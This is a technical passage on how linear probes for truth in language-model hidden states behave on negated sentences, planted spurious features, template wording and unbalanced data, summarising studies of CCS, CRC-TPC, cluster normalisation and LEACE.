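The pair gives t_A, the direction for affirmative sentences, which mixes t_G and t_P. Such pairs cannot separate the two because p never varies.

Suppose someone applies a probe with this direction to a negated sentence. Relative to the average for negated sentences, the score is

(t_G + t_P)·(τ·t_G − τ·t_P) = τ·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

where |t| is the length of a vector. The angle between the two directions drops out. If t_G is longer, the probe classifies negated sentences correctly. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it gets them systematically backwards.

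As an example of the last case, let t_G = (1, 0, 0) and t_P = (0, 2, 0). The third coordinate depends only on whether the sentence contains "not", with μ_A = (0, 0, 3) and μ_N = (0, 0, −3).

| Sentence | True? | Hidden state | Negation-pair probe | Answer-swap probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | Yes | (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 5 |
| Oslo is in Peru | No | (−1, −2, 3) | −1 | −5 |
| Oslo is not in Norway | No | (−1, 2, −3) | −1 | 3 |
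| Oslo is not in Peru | Yes | (1, −2, −3) | 1 | −3 |

The negation pair about Norway has the difference (2, 0, 6), and the one about Peru has (−2, 0, 6). Subtracting their average, (0, 0, 6), leaves (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0). The probe's direction is therefore (1, 0, 0), which scores both true sentences above both false ones. The answer-swap pair has the difference (2, 4, 0), which gives the direction (1, 2, 0). That probe separates the affirmative sentences by a wide margin but scores the false "Oslo is not in Norway" above the true "Oslo is not in Peru".

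Suppose the layer has not yet processed "not", so t_G is zero. "Oslo is in Norway" becomes (0, 2, 3) and "Oslo is not in Norway" becomes (0, 2, −3). Their difference is (0, 0, 6), which normalisation removes, so a negation pair contains no information about truth at this layer. CCS and CRC-TPC will still return a direction, but it must come from some other feature. The answer-swap pair still has the difference (0, 4, 0), which classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated sentence incorrectly.

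Answer-swap pairs therefore have the stronger signal whenever t_P is large, but part of that signal does not represent whether the sentence is true. Supervised training on both affirmative and negated statements gives the same result as negation pairs. With equal numbers of each, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones is 2t_G. This may be why Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better after training on statements together with their negations.

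A negation-pair probe can misclassify negated sentences when it scores them singly. It gives an affirmative sentence a score of τ(|t_G|² + t_G·t_P) and a negated one a score of τ(|t_G|² − t_G·t_P). If t_G and t_P overlap enough that t_G·t_P exceeds |t_G|², the negated sentence's score has the wrong sign, although the probe still chooses correctly between a claim and its negation. The overlap seems modest in Bürger and colleagues' data. Principal components are perpendicular to each other, so the cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 put t_G and t_P within about 26 degrees of perpendicular.

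CCS evidently picks up other features along with t_G. It is less accurate on unseen topics than the supervised methods, and its accuracy varies by several points between runs. Neither would be expected if negation pairs isolated only t_G, as the formula implies. In Marks and Tegmark's intervention experiment on Llama-2-13B, the CCS direction from city negation pairs also influenced the model's answers less than the difference of averages on the same sentences, with effects of 0.31 (false to true) and 0.73 (true to false) against 0.85 and 0.97. Yet all these probes classified the Spanish translations about equally well.

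### From inverted to correct within one model

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran the most detailed test of these predictions in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative sentences about cities, then tested each probe on the negated versions.

From layer 4, the probe was almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked well on both affirmative and negated sentences. Testing only affirmative sentences would therefore miss the difference between layer 6 and layer 20.

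Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variance related to truth each of the two directions explained:

| Layer | t_P | t_G | Predicted result on negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | Inverted |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Chance |
| 16 | Lower | Higher than t_P | Correct |

The last column follows from the derivation if shares of variance replace the squared lengths, which is reasonable when the directions are roughly perpendicular. The predictions for layers 7 and 16 match the AUROC results. For layer 12, the check comes from the closely related Llama 3 8B, in which Bürger and colleagues found that true and false negated sentences did not separate along t_A.

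This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measurements describe the same hidden states and the formula always fits the averages of a single topic. But it does explain why the probes fail. An AUROC near 0 requires a strong, consistent signal with the wrong sign. Random noise would not produce such a signal, but a t_P that outweighs t_G would.

Based on these shares, answer-swap pairs would contain nearly five times as much truth-related variance as negation pairs at layer 7 ((0.38 + 0.10)/0.10), and twice as much at layer 12. The shares support the prediction that negation pairs carry almost no truth signal in early layers only indirectly, because Poulis and colleagues trained these probes on affirmative sentences, not pairs. Also, t_G was weak at layer 7 but still present.

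In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention layers that bring the combined meaning of "not" to the end of the prompt are around layer 14, which is also about where t_G becomes larger than t_P. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in the older Llama-2-13B. Sentences about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in its early layers, later at right angles, and finally along a common direction. The dot product of t_A and t_N equals |t_G|² − |t_P|², so this quantity is negative in the first stage, zero in the second and positive in the third.

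Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing in the model rather than a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each group. Among statements of one polarity, both t_G and t_P add to that distance, so this criterion can lead to choosing a layer where both are strong over a later one where t_G dominates. Bürger and colleagues' finding of two directions still holds at layer 12, but someone using contrast pairs would do better to choose a layer by training a probe on one polarity and testing it on the other.

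### Differences between models

In Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, the explanation for failures on negation is the model rather than the layer or the probe. They trained four kinds of probe (logistic regression, a small neural network, a support vector machine and the difference of averages) on affirmative sentences and tested them on the negated versions. They used the same six topics as Bürger and colleagues and eight Llama models:

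| Model | Layer | Topics passed, of six |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 12, 13 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version | 12, 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 33 | 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally, but the differences between models remained large. Mistral-7B, which Bao and colleagues tested separately, passed on four topics and barely passed on a fifth. They argue that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes, because the weaker models are themselves inconsistent. They also think t_A and t_G converge as models become more capable, which is one reason they left TTPD out of the comparison.

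A probe passed a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5, a low bar that, under the formula, requires only that t_G be slightly longer than t_P for that topic. If a model had one fixed t_G and t_P, the probe would pass on all six topics or fail on all six. The results were split, so the balance between the two directions must differ from topic to topic, which the formula doesn't allow for.

The comparison also uses only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. The model may have failed on two topics because this layer is in the middle of the transition, and a probe at layer 20 might have passed on all six. Poulis and colleagues report consistently strong generalisation among simple facts, negations and conjunctions in all four of their models, the smallest with only about 2 billion parameters. A larger model may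 just be further through the transition at the selected layer. Bao and colleagues have good evidence that changing the type of probe doesn't fix a failure on negation, but weaker evidence that less capable models never reach a consistent direction.

The choice of layer does not explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA-30B, all well past the point where one would expect the transition to end. There are several possible explanations for their result, none of them established. Their training data were unbalanced, and their sentences were more varied than the templates of later studies. They also read the hidden state of the last word instead of the full stop, although early trials suggested that this made little difference. Finally, t_P may have stayed strong through the last layers of LLaMA-30B.

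A model can represent the truth of negated statements even when a probe trained on one polarity fails on the other. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions to judge statements, including negated ones about geography. Probes on the last token of the prompt classified the negated statements as true or false with accuracy at or near ceiling in every model, although several of the base models answered poorly. A probe can separate true from false negated sentences whenever t_G − t_P is long enough, regardless of whether t_G or t_P is longer. Contrast pairs should meet a harder requirement, which is to find a direction that works for both polarities.

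### What the polarity-sensitive direction represents

The formula defines t_P by its pattern of signs, and more than one feature could produce that pattern. One is the truth of the bare claim, stored before the model applies "not". Another is the probability of the text, which, as described earlier, correlates positively with truth in Marks and Tegmark's affirmative sentences and negatively in their negated ones. A direction for text probability would therefore behave much like t_P in these data.

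If t_P partly encodes plausibility, negation pairs have a further advantage. The strong association between Paris and France appears in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so it largely cancels in the difference. In an answer-swap pair, the association adds to the truth signal, and affirmative data alone can't show that the two are mixed.

The label "polarity" may also be too narrow. Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences contain no negation, yet in Llama-2-13B true and false sentences separated in opposite directions in the two sets, as they do in a set and its negations in early layers. In Llama-2-70B, the two sets shared a direction. In Llama 3 8B, Bürger and colleagues found that true and false sentences in both sets separated along t_G and not along t_P, as if the sentences had no polarity. Antonyms can therefore behave like negations in one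 model and not in another, so a pair built from "larger" and "smaller" may isolate something different in each.

### Whether a "No" ending counts as negation

Many contrast pairs follow neither of the two patterns analysed so far. For example, the original CCS pairs often end in "Yes" and "No", and the formula does not specify which polarity "Is Oslo in Norway? No" should have.

If the model treats "No" like "not", the text answered "No" has the polarity of a negated sentence. Both members of the pair then share the bare claim that Oslo is in Norway, so t_P cancels and the pair isolates t_G. If "No" is just a wrong answer, like "Peru" in place of "Norway", the polarity doesn't change, and the pair gives the mixture t_G + t_P. Yes-no answers may instead resemble the number comparisons in Llama 3 8B and involve no t_P, in which case the pair again isolates t_G.

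High accuracy on other yes-no questions can't distinguish these possibilities, because all three directions classify such questions correctly if the questions contain no negation. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* has a more suitable design. It adds both "Yes" and "No" to a statement and to its negation, making four texts per item, and checks whether the probe's scores for the statement and its negation are opposed under both endings. But its statements contrast safe with harmful content instead of true with false facts, and consistent scores don't show how much of t_P the probe's direction contains.

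The question format can also change the direction a probe learns. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, negations and conjunctions, the directions these probes learned were almost perpendicular in many layers. The t_G measured on bare statements may therefore not be the direction that matters in a yes-no prompt, so a fair test would have to estimate both directions within the question format.

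Such a test could use a layer where t_P is known to dominate, such as layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct if t_P also dominates there for questions. A researcher would train a probe on "Yes" and "No" after affirmative questions, then apply it to questions containing "not". If the probe's answers were inverted, that would indicate that "No" acts as an ordinary wrong answer, whereas correct answers would indicate that the pair had isolated t_G. The questions would have to avoid wording that seems to invite agreement, because it could reverse the answers for a different reason.

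## How templates and other prominent features take over the pairs

The texts "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" differ by one word, which changes the answer and whether it is correct. A feature that both texts share, such as the topic of the question or an opinion in the prompt, can also separate their hidden states if it changes how the model processes "Yes" and "No". A probe can then learn the shared feature instead of truth.

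### What normalisation leaves behind

To describe this, the idealised model of a hidden state needs two more terms. Let e be 1 if the text ends in "Yes" and −1 if it ends in "No". Let s be 1 if "Yes" is the correct answer and −1 if "No" is, and let f be 1 for questions that have some feature and −1 for the others. The hidden state is then

φ = c + e·d + e·s·t + f·u + e·f·v

As before, c stands for the content of the question and t for the truth direction. The vector d is the effect of the ending, and u is the effect of the feature on its own. The vector v describes how the feature changes the effect of the ending. Suppose that the correct answers and the feature are both evenly split, and that neither predicts the other. Each term then fares as follows:

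| Term | What it represents | After subtracting the group means | In the difference within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Content of the question | Stays | Cancels |
| e·d | Ending | Disappears | Absent |
| e·s·t | Truth of the text | Stays | 2s·t |
| f·u | Feature | Stays | Cancels |
| e·f·v | Feature combined with ending | Stays | 2f·v |

The normalised difference is therefore 2s·t + 2f·v. If t and v are perpendicular, CRC-TPC picks the longer one. For example, if t = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2), the four kinds of question have the differences (2, 4), (2, −4), (−2, 4) and (−2, −4). The variance is 4 along the first axis and 16 along the second, so CRC-TPC chooses the second axis, which separates the questions perfectly by the feature but classifies their truth correctly half the time. The CCS loss doesn't favour t either, because the two members of a pair have opposite scores along both v and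 t.

Stricter normalisation can't remove every combination that involves the ending, because truth is one of them. A text is true when its ending matches the correct answer. A researcher who knows about the feature can remove e·f·v by subtracting the means separately for questions with and without the feature, as Burns and colleagues did for each template. If nobody has noticed the feature, a researcher would first have to find the groups, as cluster normalisation tries to do.

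If every pair uses the same template, its wording doesn't vary and so can't act as f. But the template can still cause an artifact, because it can affect the lengths of t and v, and therefore which of them dominates.

### Combinations that nobody asked for

This account works only if the hidden state contains a term for e·f. That product is 1 when the ending and the feature agree and −1 when they differ, so it represents an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. As in the earlier calculation with "not", a linear probe cannot compute the XOR from separate terms for e and f, so the model must already represent it. But a combination like "ends in Yes, or mentions bananas, but not both" has no obvious use to the model.

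The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes experiments that convinced its author, who had been doubtful, that models represent such combinations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities and "Bob:" in front of the rest, using the same name for a sentence and its negation. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly. He then subtracted the group means of the affirmative and negated sentences separately, as CCS does with its two endings. This made "not" itself unreadable, but the probes could still read the XOR.

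The baseline accuracy on such a test is 75%, because a probe that answers "yes" whenever either feature is present is wrong about only one of the four combinations. When the author shuffled the model's weights, "Alice" and "not" remained readable, but the probe for their XOR no longer beat that baseline. The XOR must therefore be readable because of something the model learned, not just because the model has thousands of dimensions.

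Commenters on the post found weaker results in other models. One combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in an unnamed model and got over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, but had low confidence in the result. Another found that in Pythia-70m, a very small model, the XOR beat the baseline only in the last layer at one point in training. Even in LLaMA-2-13B the XOR was faint, becoming visible only around the seventh to tenth principal components, while "not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third.

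One commenter suggested that XORs arise from interference between features. If some attention heads carry information about both "Alice" and "not", they will carry slightly less about each when both are present. The representation of "Alice" then differs systematically between affirmative and negated sentences, which is enough for a probe to detect the XOR.

A second route is through "and". If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

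a XOR b = a + b − 2·(a AND b)

so a model that represents "a and b" for any purpose also makes the XOR linearly readable. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute "and" for every pair of 100 inputs, with about three inputs active at a time. In the solution the networks learned, every neuron contributed to every output, and a different linear readout of the same neurons could supply any other logical combination of two inputs. In Newgas's simplified version of this circuit, reading off a single input takes weights no larger than 4, while the XOR takes weights of up to 13.3. Larger weights amplify noise, so the XOR is available but harder to read. A toy network is only an illustration, but this agrees with the faintness of the XOR in LLaMA-2-13B.

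Even faint combinations of a feature with the ending can mislead a probe for truth, because normalisation and the difference remove the strong terms and leave only truth and other combinations with the ending. Truth may still have an advantage, since computing whether an answer is right is more useful to a model than computing whether it goes with a particular name. Whether that advantage is large enough depends on the model and the data.

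### Two theorems about the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss itself gives truth no advantage. Their first theorem concerns any yes-no feature h of the questions, however arbitrary, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Take the probe that outputs h for the text ending in "Yes" and 1 − h for the text ending in "No". Its two outputs always sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe's averaged prediction is

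[h + 1 − (1 − h)]/2 = h

so it classifies questions by whether their number of letters is even, and has the lowest possible loss.

The loss is zero when one text in each pair gets a 1 and the other a 0. It doesn't matter which text gets the 1, and the choice can differ from pair to pair, so a thousand questions allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings with zero loss. Only two of these separate the true texts from the false ones, one with 1 for true and one with 1 for false.

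The second theorem extends this to probes with outputs between 0 and 1. Start from any probe and decide how you would like it to classify each question. Wherever the probe disagrees, replace both of its outputs p by 1 − p. The new probe gives exactly the classification you wanted and has the same loss as the old one. For this proof, Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected confidence term that also rewards outputs near 1:

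min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

One question shows how the replacement works:

| | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Averaged prediction | Consistency loss | Corrected confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original outputs | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85, so "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Replaced outputs | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15, so "No" | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the original confidence term, the two rows would differ (0.04 and 0.01), but only because that term favours low outputs regardless of truth.

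Neither theorem proves that training finds such a probe, or even that a linear probe can represent it. For example, a linear probe may be unable to read the combination of a question's letter count and the ending from the hidden state. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the outcome depends on the probe, the prompt, the model and the training procedure. Training may favour truth, but the loss gives no reason to expect it.

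Using only linear probes also gives limited protection against finding a feature other than truth. If there are fewer training texts than dimensions in the hidden state, a linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling of them. LLaMA-2-13B's hidden state has 5,120 dimensions, and 1,000 pairs contain 2,000 texts. A probe fitted to an arbitrary labelling would fail on new questions, though, so features other than truth that recur across questions are a more serious problem.

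### Bananas, sheds and film reviews

Farquhar and colleagues then planted such features and checked what the probes learned. They used three older models available in 2023: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, which is T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points and compared it with PCA on the differences and with k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters.

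In the first experiment, each film review appeared in two texts, one stating that its sentiment was "positive" and the other that it was "negative". Both texts ended with the word "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. These words carried no information about the reviews.

All three methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without the added words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were included. PCA and k-means instead predicted the added word accurately, and many CCS runs predicted it with 100% accuracy. The runs differed only in their starting weights, so a researcher who trained CCS once might or might not have seen this result. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the hidden states still contained the information about sentiment.

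The successful runs must have learned the combination of word and ending, giving 1 to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed", or the reverse. A probe that gave 1 to every text with "Banana" would give both members of a pair the same output and have a loss of 1 on every pair. The combination is likely to be strong in this design because the hidden state comes from the last token, which now belongs to "Banana" or "Shed", and the information about "positive" and "negative" may enter that state differently for each word.

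The results on other data fit the rule that these methods find the feature with the largest difference. When Chinchilla classified texts into one of two topics, the first principal component corresponded to the correct choice and the second to the added word. PCA and k-means still did well on the topics, while CCS found the topic in some runs and the word in others. The added words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the original T5-11B, although CCS runs on T5-FLAN-XXL also split between the two outcomes.

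### The opinion of a character in the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment used opinions, which are more common in real data than stray words like "banana". They introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. Each text then ended with "I think it is" and one of the two labels. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. CCS now gave this result consistently. T5-FLAN-XXL showed the same pattern clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

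Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected repeated words, which is a simpler explanation than that they found what Alice believes. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the ending "positive" repeats her word and "negative" doesn't. A feature for whether the two words match would produce the same result without representing anyone's beliefs. In the formula, this match is the product of Alice's opinion and the ending, e·f, and representing repetition is useful for a language model.

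Another prominent feature may take over the pairs even without Alice. A review that calls a film "a great way to lose two hours" uses a positive word to make a negative judgement. A probe that detects whether the ending matches the tone of individual words would classify most reviews correctly but fail on this one. High accuracy on film reviews is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found truth.

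In the prompt, everyone agrees with Alice and "they always copy her answers", so a model that continues the text should predict that the speaker will agree with her too. If "true" means what the speaker would say, the probe's output is correct, although the researchers didn't intend that meaning. The probe still fails as a way to learn about the review, but the experiment shows that the pairs are ambiguous as well as that a prominent feature can lead the probe away from truth.

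A third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed her choosing topics for three short texts, and explained that she is an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. The probe then had to classify a fourth text, which Alice had not yet answered. The fourth text was about a company in half of the prompts.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer for the companies, while CCS did well on the other topics. A researcher who could check only the other topics would have thought such a probe was good. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer even for companies, though plots of the hidden states showed clusters both by correct answer and by whether the text was about a company. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with and without the anti-capitalist prompt. T5-11B did poorly in both cases, and its probes seem to have learned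 mainly whether a text was about a company.

The ambiguity is even stronger here because each text ends by stating which choice Alice says. When the topic is a company, that statement is true if it names the wrong choice. The probes that followed Alice may have tracked whether the text as written was true, while the researchers scored them on whether the choice matched the topic.

Farquhar and colleagues expect similar trouble for future methods that add more rules of logic, because a character's beliefs can obey the same rules as the truth. They also think there are too many such sets of beliefs for a researcher to inspect each one, since a model trained on the internet benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Their experiments don't show how many of these sets a linear probe could find.

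### Three ways to ask the same question

Farquhar and colleagues also tested ordinary differences in template wording, without planting a feature. They took questions from TruthfulQA, added a true or false answer to each, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The first prompt contained nothing else. The second began by telling the model to interpret the question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The third gave the same instructions to a "Professor Smith".

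On Chinchilla, the plain template gave poor accuracy, and both sets of instructions improved it, especially for PCA and k-means. The professor made little difference, so the improvement seems to come from the instructions themselves. The differences were less systematic in the other models, and T5-11B's accuracy mostly stayed at chance.

Instructions like these may help the model work out the right answer, and they also make it clearer that a question about a superstition calls for the facts and not the folklore. They may therefore have strengthened the truth signal itself, so Farquhar and colleagues go too far in arguing that a method that detected truth wouldn't depend on such instructions. The dependence is still a practical problem, because the best template was not the default one. The researchers identified it by its accuracy, which requires the labels that these methods are supposed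 to do without.

### Tests on a newer model

Canavan and colleagues tested the idea again in 2026 with more realistic features and a wider range of methods, including prompting. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. Each prompt contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, followed by the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The model had to answer "True" or "False".

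They then used one of three cues to single out one of the two solutions, chosen at random regardless of which was correct. In the sycophancy version, which tests whether methods follow an authority instead of the facts, they wrote in the prompt that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In the other two versions, they gave the solution extra punctuation or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

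| Added cue | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Professor's answer | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Changed tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is more prominent in the model than punctuation, and that punctuation is more prominent than tense. This order makes sense in terms of e·f·v. Whether the professor agrees with the first solution bears directly on whether "True" or "False" should follow, so the model is likely to combine the two. Tense has little to do with the answer, so any term that combines them is probably small.

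The results with cues don't show that these methods learn only prominent features. A professor's answer is also evidence in ordinary life, and the model may have given it some weight in judging the solution. Canavan and colleagues probed the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified problems. Choosing that layer also requires labels, so the figures may overstate how well CCS would work in a real application.

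In their other tests, Canavan and colleagues used features that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for factual correctness, which they compared with a separate, uncorrelated label for political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method still followed political leaning more closely, except ensembles that combined many principal components.

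Comments from a news site gave a similar result. Even when the question in the prompt was whether a comment was sexually explicit, almost every method's answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels. The ensembles that had not picked up political leaning on LIAR did pick up toxicity here. Changing the question in the template therefore did not reliably change what the methods measured.

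The LIAR result may be partly due to facts missing from the model. Checking a politician's claim about a budget can take research, while the claim's political leaning is often plain from the wording. If an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the facts needed to check the claim, its hidden states contain little truth signal for any method to find. This would still be a serious problem in practice, because a label-free method would return political leaning without warning that the truth signal was missing.

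Combining data sets can accidentally introduce a prominent feature. In the test that mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, some label-free methods, including CCS, did very badly. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same research, that these methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples and then uses those labels in its next prompts, failed in another way, by classifying all politically liberal answers as correct.

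### When most answers are the same

A feature can also take over because the truth signal has shrunk. As noted earlier, subtracting the group means leaves a fraction 1 − s̄² of the truth variance of a balanced set. If q is the share of training questions for which "Yes" is correct, the average s̄ is 2q − 1, and the fraction is

1 − (2q − 1)² = 4q(1 − q)

The fraction takes these values:

| Share of "Yes" answers | Truth variance left |
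|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

A mild imbalance between "Yes" and "No" answers reduces the variance of truth only slightly, but the variance falls faster as the imbalance grows. Suppose that v is half as long as t. In a balanced set, truth then has four times the variance of a rival feature, and CRC-TPC finds it easily. If the rival feature stays evenly split, its variance exceeds that of truth once 4q(1 − q) falls below one quarter, which happens when more than about 93% of the answers are "Yes".

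Imbalance causes a second problem even when the probe finds the right direction. In a balanced set, the normalised differences along t are 2 and −2, in units of the length of t. At q = 0.9, they are 0.4 for the questions whose answer is "Yes" and −3.6 for the rest. Most questions now lie close to zero, where a little noise can cause the probe to misclassify them. This affects accuracy much more than AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

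An experiment posted on a forum suggests that both problems occur. The researchers repeated part of the 2022 study but removed examples of one label to unbalance the training sets. On film reviews, both the accuracy and the AUROC of CCS fell as the imbalance grew, so the direction itself must have become worse. The decline was smaller on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and CCS was surprisingly robust on some other data sets. The formula predicts which way the effect goes, but its size depends on how strong the rival features are in each data set.

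The formula is also symmetric, because 4q(1 − q) has the same value for q and 1 − q, but the school mathematics results of Canavan and colleagues are not symmetric. Training only on correct solutions harmed both CCS and PCA, while training only on incorrect ones did not. This may be because the model's internal verdict is graded instead of being exactly 1 or −1. Some incorrect solutions contain an obvious mistake, and others contain a subtle one that leaves the verdict close to that for a correct solution. If correct solutions all receive similar verdicts, a set of incorrect solutions would vary more along t, and a probe could learn the direction from that variation alone.

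Rebalancing the training set without labels is difficult. Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier to get rough labels and then resampling, but warn that this could run into the other problems they describe. Rare cases are also hard to find this way. If 99% of the claims are true, and the classifier correctly labels 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, only about 4% of the claims it labels false are actually false. Sampling equally from the claims labeled true and those labeled false would raise the share of false claims from 1% to about 2%, and the surviving truth variance from 4% to 8%.

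Negating a random half of the claims balances the answers without a classifier. But if 99% of the original claims are true, "Yes" is correct for almost all the affirmative questions and "No" for almost all the negated ones, so the presence of "not" predicts the correct answer 99% of the time. A probe that learns to combine "not" with the "Yes" or "No" ending will be 99% accurate on this set, but it will classify every false claim as true.

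## Normalisation, erasure and control tests

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* uses cluster normalisation, which is meant to remove unidentified, unwanted features before a probe can learn them.

### Normalising within clusters

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Average the two hidden states of each pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that works out the number of clusters itself.
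3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" members from each "Yes" member and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" members.
4. Train CCS or CRC-TPC on the result.

The first step is meant to protect the truth signal. In the idealised model with an ending e and a feature f, every term that contains e has opposite signs in the two members of a pair, so these terms cancel and the average is c + f·u. This average contains the question's content and the feature, but not the truth of either text. If the clusters separate the questions by f, the unwanted term e·f·v is the same for all "Yes" members of a cluster, and the subtraction removes it.

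Laurito and colleagues repeated several of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, mainly on Mistral-7B, with 50 probe fits for each:

| Test | CCS, usual normalisation | CCS, clustered | CRC-TPC, usual | CRC-TPC, clustered | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word after each film review | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion in the prompt | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
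| Common claims, plain template | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Common claims, "Professor Smith" template | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Clustering made a large difference with the random words, though both methods stayed well below the supervised probe. With Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but hardly changed CRC-TPC, so a high-variance direction other than truth probably remained. The problem was milder here than in the original experiments. Only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B tracked Alice's opinion, and in the experiment where the prompt does not state her opinion, probes on three models were accurate with either normalisation.

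Clustering did not remove the effect of the choice of template, because each data set used only one template and so had no template feature to remove. The supervised probe scored 81% with both templates, so the professor's instructions did not make truth easier to find with labels. They seem to have made truth more prominent relative to other features, which only affects methods that don't use labels.

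### When the clusters line up with truth

The earlier formula for unbalanced sets applies to each cluster separately, so a cluster whose questions all have the same correct answer loses its truth signal entirely. Clusters could be as small as five pairs, and when the answers are evenly split overall, one in 16 clusters of that size will have the same correct answer throughout by chance.

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the average of a pair to contain no information about truth, and say that this seems to hold in practice. It may not hold in general. For example, "positive" is the correct label for a film review exactly when the review is favourable, and both members of the pair contain the same review. If the review's tone is prominent in the average, the clusters will separate the reviews by the correct answer.

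Negation pairs carry a greater risk. According to the formula of Bürger and colleagues, the average of a claim and its negation is

(μ_A + μ_N)/2 + τ·t_P

where τ is the truth value of the claim, as before. The general truth direction cancels, but the polarity-sensitive one doesn't. In the earlier example with Oslo, the average of the pair about Norway is (0, 2, 0), and the average of the pair about Peru is (0, −2, 0). Clustering such averages would put the true claims in one group and the false claims in the other, and normalising within the groups would leave nothing for a probe to find. This is a deduction from the formula, and the experiments above don't test it, because they all used answer-swap pairs. It suggests avoiding cluster normalisation on negation pairs at layers where t_P is strong.

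### Erasing the ending

Erasure removes every linear trace of a feature that the researcher can name. In *LEACE*, Belrose describes a formula that provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a chosen concept while changing the hidden states as little as possible. EleutherAI, a research group, applied the formula to contrast pairs in a follow-up to CCS that began in 2023, to erase information about which member of a pair each hidden state came from and which wording of the claim the text used.

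For the members of a pair, LEACE has nearly the same purpose as the usual normalisation, which already gives the two groups equal means. The main difference is that LEACE applies one transformation to every hidden state, whereas normalisation subtracts a separate mean for each group and so requires knowing which group a text belongs to.

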